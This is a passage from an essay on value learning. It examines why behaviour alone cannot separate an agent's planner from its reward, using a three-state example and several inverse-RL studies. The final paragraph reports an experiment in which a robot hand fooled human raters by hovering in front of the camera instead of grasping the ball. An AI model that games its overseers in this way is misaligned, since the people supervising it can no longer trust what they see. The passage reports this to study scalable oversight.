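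Under plain Kolmogorov complexity, though, a computable planner limits the gap between the complexity of the policy and that of the goal. In the maze, the policy takes about 1,014 bits and the goal takes 14, but the difference is just the length of the route-finding program, which would be the same for any goal. To reflect the effort of planning, the measure must also count computation. *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* develops an approach of this kind and treats the version that ignores computation as a toy model. In the comments, its author also concedes that one conjecture is false as stated, because the agent's behaviour remains optimal if we assign zero value to everything that follows some action it never takes. Ng and Russell's ambiguity therefore remains even after the contrived rewards are excluded.

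Simplicity is more useful once the planner is fixed. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues combined a simplicity prior over goals with a planner that takes the best action apart from occasional random moves, to judge whether a system was an agent or "just a device". But even with a fixed planner, the simplest reward may be the wrong one. In the three-state example, (0, 0, 1) is simpler in most languages than the true reward because it does not need the number 0.3, so a simplicity prior would make the same mistake as Ng and Russell's linear programme.

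### Is the intended pair more complex?

Skalse and Abate describe Armstrong and Mindermann's results as impossibility theorems for a learner that prefers jointly simple pairs. The propositions show that degenerate pairs will always be among the simplest, but they do not prove that the intended pair is more complex. To support that further claim, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable pair for a human policy has complexity well above the minimum. They cannot state the conjecture precisely, because defining "reasonable" precisely would solve most of the problem.

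A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, the chain rule, makes the claim clearer. The complexity of two objects together is the complexity of the first plus the complexity of the second given the first, up to a small logarithmic term. Since a pair determines its policy, this gives

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π).

The last term is the number of extra bits we need to specify the pair once we have the policy. It is close to zero for the degenerate pairs and, if the conjecture is right, large for the intended pair.

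Suppose the agent in the maze takes a wrong turn at 50 of the squares, with no evident pattern. Listing these exceptions takes about 15 bits each, or 750 in total. Every compatible pair needs these bits because it must reproduce the policy. But the intended pair must also record which turns are mistakes and which are detours that the agent enjoys. If no rule separates the two, this takes up to 50 more bits. A pair in which every wrong turn is a mistake doesn't need the extra bits, so the simplicity prior gives it up to 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion, times as much weight as the intended pair.

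Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments that, for real people, the intended planner-reward pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. First, human biases are very detailed. The planner must specify how strongly anchoring, for example, affects each person in each situation, including why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, the intended pair implies a figure for the person's regret in every state, whereas in the degenerate pairs the agent either never errs or always does. Third, people judge each other's mistakes easily, but Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which also feel simple and are very hard to program.

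This shows that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The strength of anchoring for chocolate affects what people do, so every compatible pair must account for it. Such detail counts against the intended pair only where it isn't needed to reproduce the behaviour, as with the 50 labels in the maze.

The second argument is that people's judgements about mistakes vary even when the behaviour is the same, so the behaviour does not settle them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In another, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other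 side. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. A decomposition of behaviour into a planner and a reward therefore contains information about whoever made it.

How much this supports the conjecture depends on what "intended" means. If the pair must agree with human judgement, as Armstrong and Mindermann require, then variation in that judgement does mean that specifying the pair takes extra bits. If instead some fact in the brain determines what a person is pursuing, disagreement among observers shows only that observers are often wrong about it.

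The last argument is that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes, and have failed. Economists can infer preferences from choices by assuming rationality, but then every mistake looks deliberate. Philosophers have proposed other methods, but these are disputed or too vague to apply. This is evidence that such a rule is hard to find, but a short rule can also be hard to find. If the intended pair were the shortest program for a policy, someone with the policy and unlimited time could find it by trying all the programs of that length. The instructions for this search are short, although no computer could ever complete it for a human's policy.

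### The reply that the argument proves too much

In 2019 a critic proposed a rival hypothesis based on these gaps, that the shortest program for a person's policy applies the intended planner to the intended reward. This hypothesis is consistent with both propositions and contradicts only the conjecture. If it were true, the degenerate pairs would contain the intended pair plus a few instructions, as in the maze, so the intended pair would be slightly simpler.

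Armstrong defended the conjecture with an argument about information, which he restated in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour, so a learner that has only the behaviour must get the rest from somewhere else. When a reader doubted this, the reply was that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any account with biases.

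The critic had already objected that containing more information does not make something more complex. A program that prints the first million digits of √2 contains a method for calculating them, which the digits alone do not, yet it is far shorter than the digits. Likewise, a biased planner may be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The claim that people are always rational looks short only because it leaves out the reward function, which must then reproduce every quirk of their behaviour. Suppose the 50 wrong turns in the maze all come from a habit of turning left when tired. A model of the habit might take 100 bits instead of 750, and it would label the turns as mistakes without needing any more bits.

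Armstrong accepted that a simple route from policy to biases might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that none does. This evidence is weak, because a short route could exist and still be impossible to find in practice. The conjecture is plausible, but neither side has shown whether it is true.

The critic also argued that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as a planner-reward pair explains a policy. Degenerate combinations exist here too. The initial conditions might be empty, with a single law that specifies every event, or the initial conditions might list every event while the laws do nothing. These are only slightly more complex than the simplest combination, for the same reason as before, yet most people trust Occam's razor in physics.

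The obvious answer is that a degenerate physics still predicts events correctly, which is often all anyone wants from it, whereas a machine meant to help someone needs the reward itself. The critic replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the only law is a list of actual events, then publishing the nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing.

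Another reader gave a better answer. A physical law turns each state of the world into the next, so physicists see the same law act on a vast number of different inputs. Someone observing a person, however, sees the planner applied to only one reward. To learn the planner the way physicists learn laws, the observer would have to see it applied to many different rewards and know what those rewards were.

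Everyday judgements about motives do seem to use simplicity. Suppose someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective charities. A separate bias could explain each of these facts, but it is simpler to suppose that the person wants to look generous, and many people would conclude that. The critic offered this as a case in which Occam's razor works, but suspected that it would eventually fail for a different reason. The simplest model of a brain may have many parts, none of them clearly a planner or a reward. People would then have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct, and they could not settle this by program length.

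According to Armstrong, the decomposition feels easy because people already have a theory of mind, a built-in sense of how others think and what they want. Given that theory, the intended pair takes little further description. If we built that theory into the programming language, the intended pair would be among the simplest in that language. But we would have supplied the answer ourselves by choosing that language, much as in the rigged language where "0" outputs the intended pair.

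## The three ambiguities compared

If simplicity does not single out the intended planner-reward pair, more experiments might. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who watches an optimal agent in well-chosen environments can recover its reward up to shifting and rescaling. To find out whether this still works when the planner is unknown, we need to define how a planner behaves across environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner's behaviour only within a single environment.

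### A common frame

We can give the planner the environment as a second input and write p(R, E) for the policy that an agent with planner p and reward R follows in environment E. The optimal planner, for example, outputs a policy with the highest return under R in E. An ambiguity arises whenever different inputs produce the same policies.

In representational unidentifiability, the observer knows the planner, and two rewards produce the same policies in every environment. In experimental unidentifiability, the observer also knows the planner, but the two rewards produce the same policies only in the environments observed so far and would produce different ones in some other environment. In planner-reward ambiguity, the observer does not know the planner, and different pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′) of planner and reward can produce the same policies.

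Economists frame the problem similarly. Rawat and Rust write behaviour as a function of the agent's discount factor, its reward and its beliefs about the transition probabilities, and ask whether all three can be recovered from behaviour, which is impossible without further restrictions. In our terms, the discount factor and the beliefs belong to the planner, so this version leaves part of the planner unknown but still assumes that the agent maximises something. Rawat and Rust add that beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known. For example, if a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, their choices are evidence about what they expect to happen.

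Suppose the agent randomises in a way the observer understands, and rewards depend on actions. A state with n actions then has n unknown rewards but supplies only n − 1 independent probabilities. In the three-state example, the observer has to infer five rewards from two probabilities. Even with a known planner, the observer is one number short for every state. Potential shaping uses this freedom, and Rawat and Rust describe how economists remove it by imposing one restriction per state. An unknown bias in the planner adds unknowns but no observations.

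Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that negating both parts of a pair preserves behaviour concerns a single environment, but it extends to all of them in one line. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R, E) = p(−R, E). Then, for every environment E,

(−p)(−R, E) = p(−(−R), E) = p(R, E).

No choice of environments can separate the two pairs, however many the experimenter tries.

Negation is one case of a general construction. Let t be any reversible change to a reward, such as doubling it or swapping the rewards of A and C. The planner p′(R′, E) = p(t⁻¹(R′), E) first undoes t and then plans as p would, so with the reward t(R) it behaves exactly as p does with R. The same construction produces a harmless ambiguity when t doubles the reward and a very harmful one when t negates it.

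### Amin and Singh's procedure on an anti-rational agent

Suppose an agent has the reward (1, 0.7, 0) over three states and an anti-rational planner, so it always picks the policy with the lowest return. An experimenter who assumes the agent is optimal runs Amin and Singh's procedure, which finds the best and worst states by comparing states in pairs and then measures the remaining state with gambles.

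When the agent chooses between A and B, it goes to B because B gives it less reward, and the experimenter concludes that B is at least as good as A. For the same reason, the agent goes to C when the alternative is either A or B. The experimenter therefore ranks C best and A worst, which reverses the true ranking.

Next, the agent in B can stay and receive 0.7 per step, or take a gamble that moves it permanently to A or C. It takes the gamble whenever the average reward afterwards is below 0.7.

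| Probability of landing in A | True average reward per step after the gamble | Agent's choice | Experimenter's range for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |

The choices and the ranges are the same as for an optimal agent with the reward (0, 0.3, 1). The search therefore converges on 0.3, and the procedure returns (0, 0.3, 1), the exact reverse of the true reward. The estimates for A and C are both wrong by 1, the largest error possible between two canonical forms. This does not contradict Amin and Singh's theorem, which assumes an optimal agent. But the experimenter could not tell from the data that this assumption is false, since every choice satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities for the wrong reward.

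The procedure also works well for some other unknown planners. An agent that looks only one step ahead makes the same choices in these contests and gambles as a far-sighted one, because each option leads directly to the state or states where the agent will stay. The experimenter would recover its reward correctly without learning that it was short-sighted. So the experimenter does not need to know how far ahead the agent looks, but does need to know whether it is trying to raise or lower its return.

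Opposite rewards can fit the same act even without anything as strange as an anti-rational agent, because the agent's beliefs may also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that he probably has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact negatives in this hand, and Alice acts rationally on her beliefs in both accounts.

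Another experiment could help here. If Alice could see that Bob's cards were weak, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could learn what Alice wants by watching her when she knew Bob's hand, but they point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people. Here we would be assuming that Alice doesn't misjudge cards she can see. More environments can therefore reduce planner-reward ambiguity if the observer has already ruled out enough planners, but without such restrictions the reversed pair always remains.

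### Which degenerate pairs survive

The indifferent planner also can't be ruled out by any number of experiments. It doesn't need a growing list of policies, because its program can run the intended planner-reward pair in each new environment, as it did in the maze.

The greedy pair, which rewards whatever action the agent takes, is more fragile. Suppose the agent is optimal with the reward (0, 0.3, 1). In the original environment it moves from B to C, so moving must have the higher reward in B. In the contest between A and B, moving from B would lead to A, so the agent stays, and staying must have the higher reward. No single assignment of rewards to the two actions can meet both requirements. The anti-greedy pair, which is the negative of the greedy pair, fails for the same reason.

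We can rescue both pairs by including the environment in the state, so that "moving from B in the original environment" and "moving from B in the contest" have separate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up allows this because a state can encode the agent's whole history. Amin and Singh rule it out by assuming one reward over the same states in every experiment. Their assumption is reasonable if the aim is prediction, since a reward that can change with every environment gives no basis for predicting behaviour in the next one.

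But some rewards seem to depend on circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann model manipulation with a similar device, a flag in each state that shows whether someone has overridden the person's behaviour, for instance with drugs or coercive brain surgery. The person acts differently when the flag is on, and at least two accounts fit. The first is that the person is rational throughout and has a reward that changes with the flag. The second is that the reward stays the same and the planner stops responding to it. An observer who insists on a single unchanging reward will choose the second account, which seems right for surgery. The same rule would give the wrong answer for someone who likes noise at a party and quiet in a library.

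### What each confusion costs

Suppose a machine acts for the agent, starting in A, and uses the reward the observer inferred. If the observer inferred (0, 0.6, 2) instead of (0, 0.3, 1), the machine makes the same choices in every environment, so the rescaling does the agent no harm.

If the observer infers rewards of (0.5, 0, 1) for A, B and C instead of the true (0, 0.3, 1), the machine still acts optimally in the original environment. When the door from B to C closes, leaving only A and B within reach, the machine stays in A and gets a true return of 0. Its regret is 2.7, the return it would have got by going to B.

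Now suppose the agent is the anti-rational one with the reward (1, 0.7, 0), and the observer again infers (0, 0.3, 1). In the original environment, the machine goes to C by the fastest route. Its return is 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.63, whereas staying in A would have earned 10. The regret is 8.37, the largest possible from A.

| Confusion | What the observer takes as known | Effect of more environments | Regret in the original environment | Regret when only A and B are in reach |
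|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6, 2) for (0, 0.3, 1): representational, scale | the planner | none | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) for (0, 0.3, 1): representational, constant reward | the planner | none | anything from 0 to 8.37 | anything from 0 to 2.7 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) for (0, 0.3, 1): experimental | the planner | can remove it | 0 | 2.7 |
| Optimal planner with (0, 0.3, 1) for anti-rational planner with (1, 0.7, 0): planner-reward | nothing about the planner | none | 8.37 | 2.7 |

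The last two rows differ more in where the loss occurs than in its size. With the door closed, both the experimental error and the planner-reward error lose 2.7, the most that can be lost there. But the experimental error causes no loss in the environment where the observer watched the agent, and a well-chosen experiment can expose it. The planner-reward error reverses the reward and causes the greatest possible loss in every environment, including the first, because a policy with the highest return under one reward has the lowest under its negative. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 between a reward and a rescaled copy, and 1 between a non-trivial reward and its negative.

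The second row shows that representational ambiguity is not always harmless. The zero reward fits everything the agent could do and gives a machine no guidance. A machine that used it might stay in A for ever and lose 8.37, or toss a coin at each step to decide whether to move and lose 1.23 on average. Amin and Singh's definition of successful identification rules out the zero reward for an agent with real preferences. An observer could also reject it because, with an optimal planner, it permits all four combinations of staying and moving in A and B, so it does not predict which one the agent will use. That objection does not apply to the indifferent planner, which predicts the observed policy exactly but gives a machine no guidance either.

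Most mistakes about planners would do less harm than a complete reversal. For the agent with the reward (0, 0.3, 1) that halves the chance of landing in A when weighing a gamble, Amin and Singh's procedure wrongly puts B's reward near zero but still ranks the three states correctly. A machine using that estimate loses nothing in the original environment or when the door closes. But if it is in B and can take a gamble with a 1% chance of C and a 99% chance of A, it accepts and loses 2.61 on average compared with staying. Like an experimental error, this mistake is harmless in familiar conditions and can be quite harmful elsewhere, but watching the agent take more gambles would not correct it.

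### The noisily rational agent

A noisily rational agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and behaving optimally afterwards, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Doubling every reward doubles Q, so halving β at the same time leaves βQ, and therefore the behaviour, unchanged.

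For example, let β be 2 and the reward (0, 0.3, 1). In B, moving is worth 0.63 more than staying, so the odds of moving are e^(2 × 0.63), or about 3.5 to 1. With β = 1 and the reward (0, 0.6, 2), the difference is 1.26 and the odds are again e^1.26. Halving β and doubling the rewards leaves the odds unchanged for every choice in every environment. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this trade-off for players in competitive games, using a temperature that is the inverse of β. Multiplying the temperature and the rewards by the same positive number leaves the players' behaviour unchanged, so if the temperature is unknown, behaviour does not determine the scale of the rewards.

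This case belongs to two of the categories. It is a planner-reward ambiguity because the two agents have different planners and different rewards but behave alike. However, the rewards differ only in scale, so a machine acting for either agent would do the same thing. The ambiguity is therefore as harmless as a representational one unless the scale matters, as it does when a machine must divide its help between two people. A careless person with strong desires and a careful person with weak ones can behave identically, so the machine could not tell from their choices who needed its help more.

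Economists who study travel face the same problem. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) write in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that the weights in a route-choice model can be interpreted behaviourally only if the analyst has properly fixed their scale, among other conditions. Some useful quantities don't depend on the scale. For example, the amount of money a driver would pay to save a minute is a ratio of two weights, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

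The trade-off is exact only if rewards can take any size and the data are unlimited. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it in practice with simulated experts in grid worlds at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, fitting each expert with all four values of β. Using the wrong value affected what the method learned, by an amount that depended on the number of demonstrations. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality seemed safer than overestimating it.

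The trade-off is also harmless only because β is positive. By the negation proof, a noisily rational agent has a counterpart with the opposite reward that behaves identically. The counterpart calculates the lowest return it could get after each action and favours the actions for which this is lowest. Skalse and Abate exclude such an agent from their model by defining β as positive and assuming that the agent favours better actions. This prevents uncertainty about β from becoming uncertainty about the direction of the agent's preferences.

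### Is it a third kind?

Armstrong and Mindermann present their ambiguity as a third kind, alongside Amin and Singh's two. Skalse and Abate instead discuss Armstrong and Mindermann's paper among attempts to reduce misspecification, the mismatch between the planner a method assumes and the agent's actual planner.

Skalse and Abate's own framework gives a good reason to treat the two as one problem. Suppose the observer assumes that f turns rewards into behaviour, but the agent uses g. For an agent with the true reward R*, the observer infers some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The mistake is harmless if R_H is always equivalent to R*. They prove that, provided f would identify the reward well enough if it were correct, this happens exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that turns every reward into an equivalent one. The same test covers both the mildest case and the worst. If the agent's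 β is half what the observer assumes, t harmlessly halves the reward, but if the agent is anti-rational, t flips its sign, so the observer infers the opposite of what the agent wants.

On this view, ambiguity and misspecification are the same problem for two different observers. An observer who considers both an optimal planner with rewards (0, 0.3, 1) and an anti-rational one with rewards (1, 0.7, 0) is uncertain, while one who assumes the optimal planner is certain and may be wrong. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* describes the rewards as unidentifiable when the temperature is unknown, and the model as misspecified when the temperature is fixed at the wrong value.

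But some misspecification can be detected from the data. Suppose an agent choosing between two options at a time picks B over A, C over B and A over C. All three choices are optimal only if the options have equal reward, so an observer who assumed that the agent was optimal and not indifferent among the options would discover the mistake. Planner-reward ambiguity covers the mistakes that the data do not reveal.

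The distinction affects how we should address the problem. Skalse and Abate suggest that findings from psychology can make models of human behaviour more accurate, though never perfect. If accuracy means predicting what people do, these findings will remove mistakes of the first sort. They will not help with the anti-rational agent, because both pairs already predict its every choice. To call one pair more accurate, we need a standard other than the agent's behaviour.

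Someone might object that planner-reward ambiguity is really representational. Amin and Singh say that rewards which lead to the same behaviour in every environment are "simply different representations of the same incentives". If we apply this to pairs of planner and reward, "wants to reach C and plans well" and "wants to avoid C and plans as badly as possible" become two notations for one agent. A philosopher who thinks that wanting something is only a disposition to act in certain ways might accept that, and would deny that the observer could choose the wrong pair.

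The two descriptions call for opposite help. A machine that acts on the first takes the agent to C, while one that acts on the second keeps it in A. Rescaling a reward never creates this conflict, so Amin and Singh can safely ignore differences of scale. If the planner is fixed as optimal, two rewards that produce the same behaviour in every environment also imply the same best outcome for the agent, except in the special case of a constant reward. Identical behaviour no longer guarantees this when the planner can vary, so Armstrong and Mindermann are right to treat their ambiguity as a separate kind.

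## Assumptions and evidence that separate planner from reward

Most onlookers would agree that someone who leaves home late and misses a train probably did not want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational.

According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggested in 2009 that people understand one another by inverse planning, in which an observer uses a mental model of rational action to infer what someone wanted from what they did. If that is right, people share an assumption of rationality when they interpret behaviour. The assumption could be false even if everyone shares it, but a machine meant to judge people as they judge each other would still need it.

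Armstrong and Mindermann want the weakest assumptions that are enough to separate the planner from the reward. Noisy rationality is too strong, because it rules out bias, and simplicity is too weak. A quick test of a candidate assumption is whether it excludes the reversed pair, in which both the planner and the reward change sign. No choice of environment excludes that pair, and neither does an assumption that holds equally well of the original and reversed pairs. "The agent plans the same way everywhere" and "few states carry a reward" both fail the test. In the three-state example, "the agent prefers C to A" passes, because it rules out the reward (0, −0.3, −1). But it still allows the reward (0.3, 0, 1) with a planner that mistakes A for B, and that planner also always moves.

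One could try to base a less arbitrary assumption on evolution. Perhaps many biases were the best use of a limited brain in the environments where people evolved, in which case we could use a theory of those environments to predict people's planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also point out that this approach wrongly treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

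### Naming the biases in advance

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specify some likely mistakes in advance and infer from the data which ones a person makes. The person may have false beliefs about the world, discount *hyperbolically*, or both. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and a step of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Once the 30 days have passed, they change their mind and take the $100, a reversal that never happens with a constant discount factor.

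How such a person plans depends on whether they anticipate the change. A *naive* planner expects to stick to today's plan. A *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a walker who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch was closer to the starting point, so someone who only wanted doughnuts would have gone there. A naive hyperbolic planner might well take this walk. Suppose the café is worth 10 and is 8 steps from the start, the nearer branch is 5 steps from the start, and the walker later reaches a point 1 step from the other branch and 3 from the café. With k = 1, the walker sets off for the café only if 10/9 is more than u/6, where u is the value of a doughnut, and gives in only if u/2 is more than 10/4. Both hold if u is between 5 and 6.67. This walker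 therefore values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut at close range. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

The method describes each possible agent by its utilities, its beliefs, its value of k, its type (naive, sophisticated or neither) and a noise parameter α. This parameter works like β for the noisily rational agent and runs from 0 (random choice) to infinity (perfect maximising). Starting from uniform priors over bounded ranges, the program calculates how probable each combination is given the observed walks. Often several combinations explain the walks well. For example, if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the second walker may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

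In a third example, the same walker gets doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. The model gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the trip to the café as noise.

As with β, restricting α to positive values excludes the reversed pair. If α could be negative, and the priors on α and the utilities were symmetric around zero, the probability that the walker prefers the café would be exactly 50%, however many walks were in the data. So the range of a noise parameter contains a very strong normative assumption that a reader could easily miss.

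Evans and colleagues checked the model against people's judgements. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. This group gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. Here too the model and the people agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk, although false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency. Another 50 people saw the three walks along with two doughnut trips, and 54% of them thought that the walker preferred the café.

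That last figure is close to the model's 59%, but it is weak evidence. It represents 27 of 50 people, and the reported 7-point margin of error includes an even split. It does count against the rule that what people choose most often is what they like best, since under that rule nearly everyone should have answered "doughnuts".

Human judgement is a reasonable standard for checking whether a program shares people's normative assumptions, but it cannot establish whether the walker really prefers the café. Evans and colleagues name finding another standard as a priority. The method also handles only the biases on its list, so any other bias can still distort the inferred reward. Researchers have kept extending the list. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* adds attention, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*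 (2026) lets how far a person looks ahead vary from state to state.

### Learning the planner from data

If no list of biases is ever complete, an alternative is to learn the planner as well as the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Psychologists would call this the planning fallacy. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

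Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They acknowledge that this does not rule out the reversed pair, so they add one of two further assumptions.

One assumption is that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The program learns the planner from those tasks, then holds it fixed while inferring rewards in the others. This excludes the reversed pair. If we know that an agent's reward is (0, 0.3, 1) and see it leave A, it cannot be anti-rational, because an anti-rational agent would have stayed.

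The alternative is to assume that the person is close to optimal. The program first trains its planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour. The reversed pair would still fit perfectly, but it is far from the starting point, so training is unlikely to reach it.

The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculation of values from the Bellman equation. Shah and colleagues tested it on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without noise: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about where a move would lead, and underconfident. Every method received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the method with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of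 them. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true return as a percentage of the best possible. The scores below are averages over the demonstrators.

| Method | Noiseless demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes a noisily rational demonstrator | 75 | 85 | 80 |
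| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, starts near optimal and learns both together | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learns both together from a random start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. With an optimal demonstrator, for example, the exact planner scored 98%, while the two learning methods scored 87% and 89%. They recommend a compromise between learning everything and building in known biases.

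Their conclusion fits the results for noiseless demonstrators, where an exact planner that ignored every bias did better than either learning method, but not the results for noisy ones, where the same planner scored about 40 points lower than the learned planners. The comparison did not include an exact planner designed for noisy demonstrators, which might have done well with both groups.

In the fifth row, both the planner and the reward were free and training began from a random start. This version predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids better than any other method, with 72% correct against 64% for the version that started near optimal, so anyone choosing a method by predictive accuracy would have picked it. Yet its inferred rewards were useless. They scored 2.6% for every one of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests that they hardly depended on the behaviour.

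Both successful assumptions have drawbacks. To get known rewards, an experimenter could pay people to reach certain squares, but would then be assuming that they want the money and don't much care about anything else. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge comes from strong prior beliefs about what people want. Assuming one planner for similar tasks is also demanding, because people use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. And since all the demonstrators were simulated, we can't tell from the study how near to optimal a real person has to be.

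### Looking inside the agent

When behaviour fits two accounts, an observer might examine the process that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest doing this for Alice, a poker player whose call could mean that she wants Bob's money or that she wants him to win. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat her, so her cards give her a 99.9% chance of winning. Suppose that someone judging only by Bob's confident manner would put her chance at 20%.

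| | Wants to win | Wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the cards: 99.9% | call | fold |
| Goes by Bob's manner: 20% | fold | call |

Alice's call is consistent with two motives, and knowing her algorithm could show which one she has. One candidate program calculates a number, P_win, from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other calculates P_win from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Someone who could read the code would see that Alice is playing for money if she runs the first program and pursuing Bob if she runs the second. Both programs make the same decision in this hand, so the code gives information about her motive that the decision doesn't.

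But this reading relies on the variable names, which don't affect what the program computes. Suppose we rename P_win in the second program P_lose and change nothing else. The program now seems to estimate from Bob's manner how likely Alice is to lose, and to call when a loss is unlikely, as someone who wanted money would. Renaming the variable has reversed the goal we read in the program.

Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of what makes an internal symbol stand for one thing and not another. It is even harder in a brain, because nobody has labelled the variables and we do not know what they are. If the number rises when Bob shows weak cards, it presumably stands for Alice's chance of winning, but this inference assumes that Alice's beliefs roughly follow the facts. If she systematically misread cards, the same number could stand for her chance of losing. Internal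 evidence can therefore exclude the reversed pair only if we assume something about what the internals mean. That assumption may be much easier to defend than one about Alice's motives, especially if the same variable behaves sensibly in thousands of other hands.

### Asking people to compare

People can also reveal what they want by choosing the better of two short records of behaviour. The person judging does not have to plan, but false beliefs can still affect the choice. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In one record it takes a single step to the left edge of a grid. In the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. Most people would prefer the longer record, although its total reward is lower, because they think about what will happen next. Someone who believes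 that the left edge leads round to the right, where the treasure is, would prefer the shorter one. A program that assumed this person's beliefs were correct would infer that they liked the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a record by the rewards it contains plus V, the value the person expects to follow from its final state. This expectation may be quite wrong. The program fits both the rewards and V to the person's choices, so it learns goals and beliefs together.

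In the three-state example, suppose a person compares the record B, B, C with the record A, B, C. Both end in C, so whatever the person expects to happen afterwards adds the same amount to each and cancels. This leaves 2b for the first record and a + b for the second. The person should choose the first if b is greater than a, which the agent's own behaviour could not establish.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that any rewards and values that reproduce all the person's preferences between records also give the right preferences between complete futures. They assume that some reward function expresses those preferences, and that people rank records by the futures they imagine following from them. They also assume that the person picks the preferred record more than half the time, and call this perhaps the weakest assumption of its kind that makes learning possible. This assumption excludes the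 reversed pair. If a rater reliably picked the worse record, the program would fit the choices perfectly with every reward and value reversed.

They tested the method with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side, and so put a high value on all the corners. The program recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but even on this small grid it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of records that ended in the same state made learning faster. The experiment shows that the method can correct for false beliefs when people choose by the rule the program assumes, as the simulated people did. It did not test whether real people choose this way.

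Raters can also be wrong about what they see. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, but the raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose attributing the approval to what the rater believed had happened. If we know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from the approval that the rater likes grasping.

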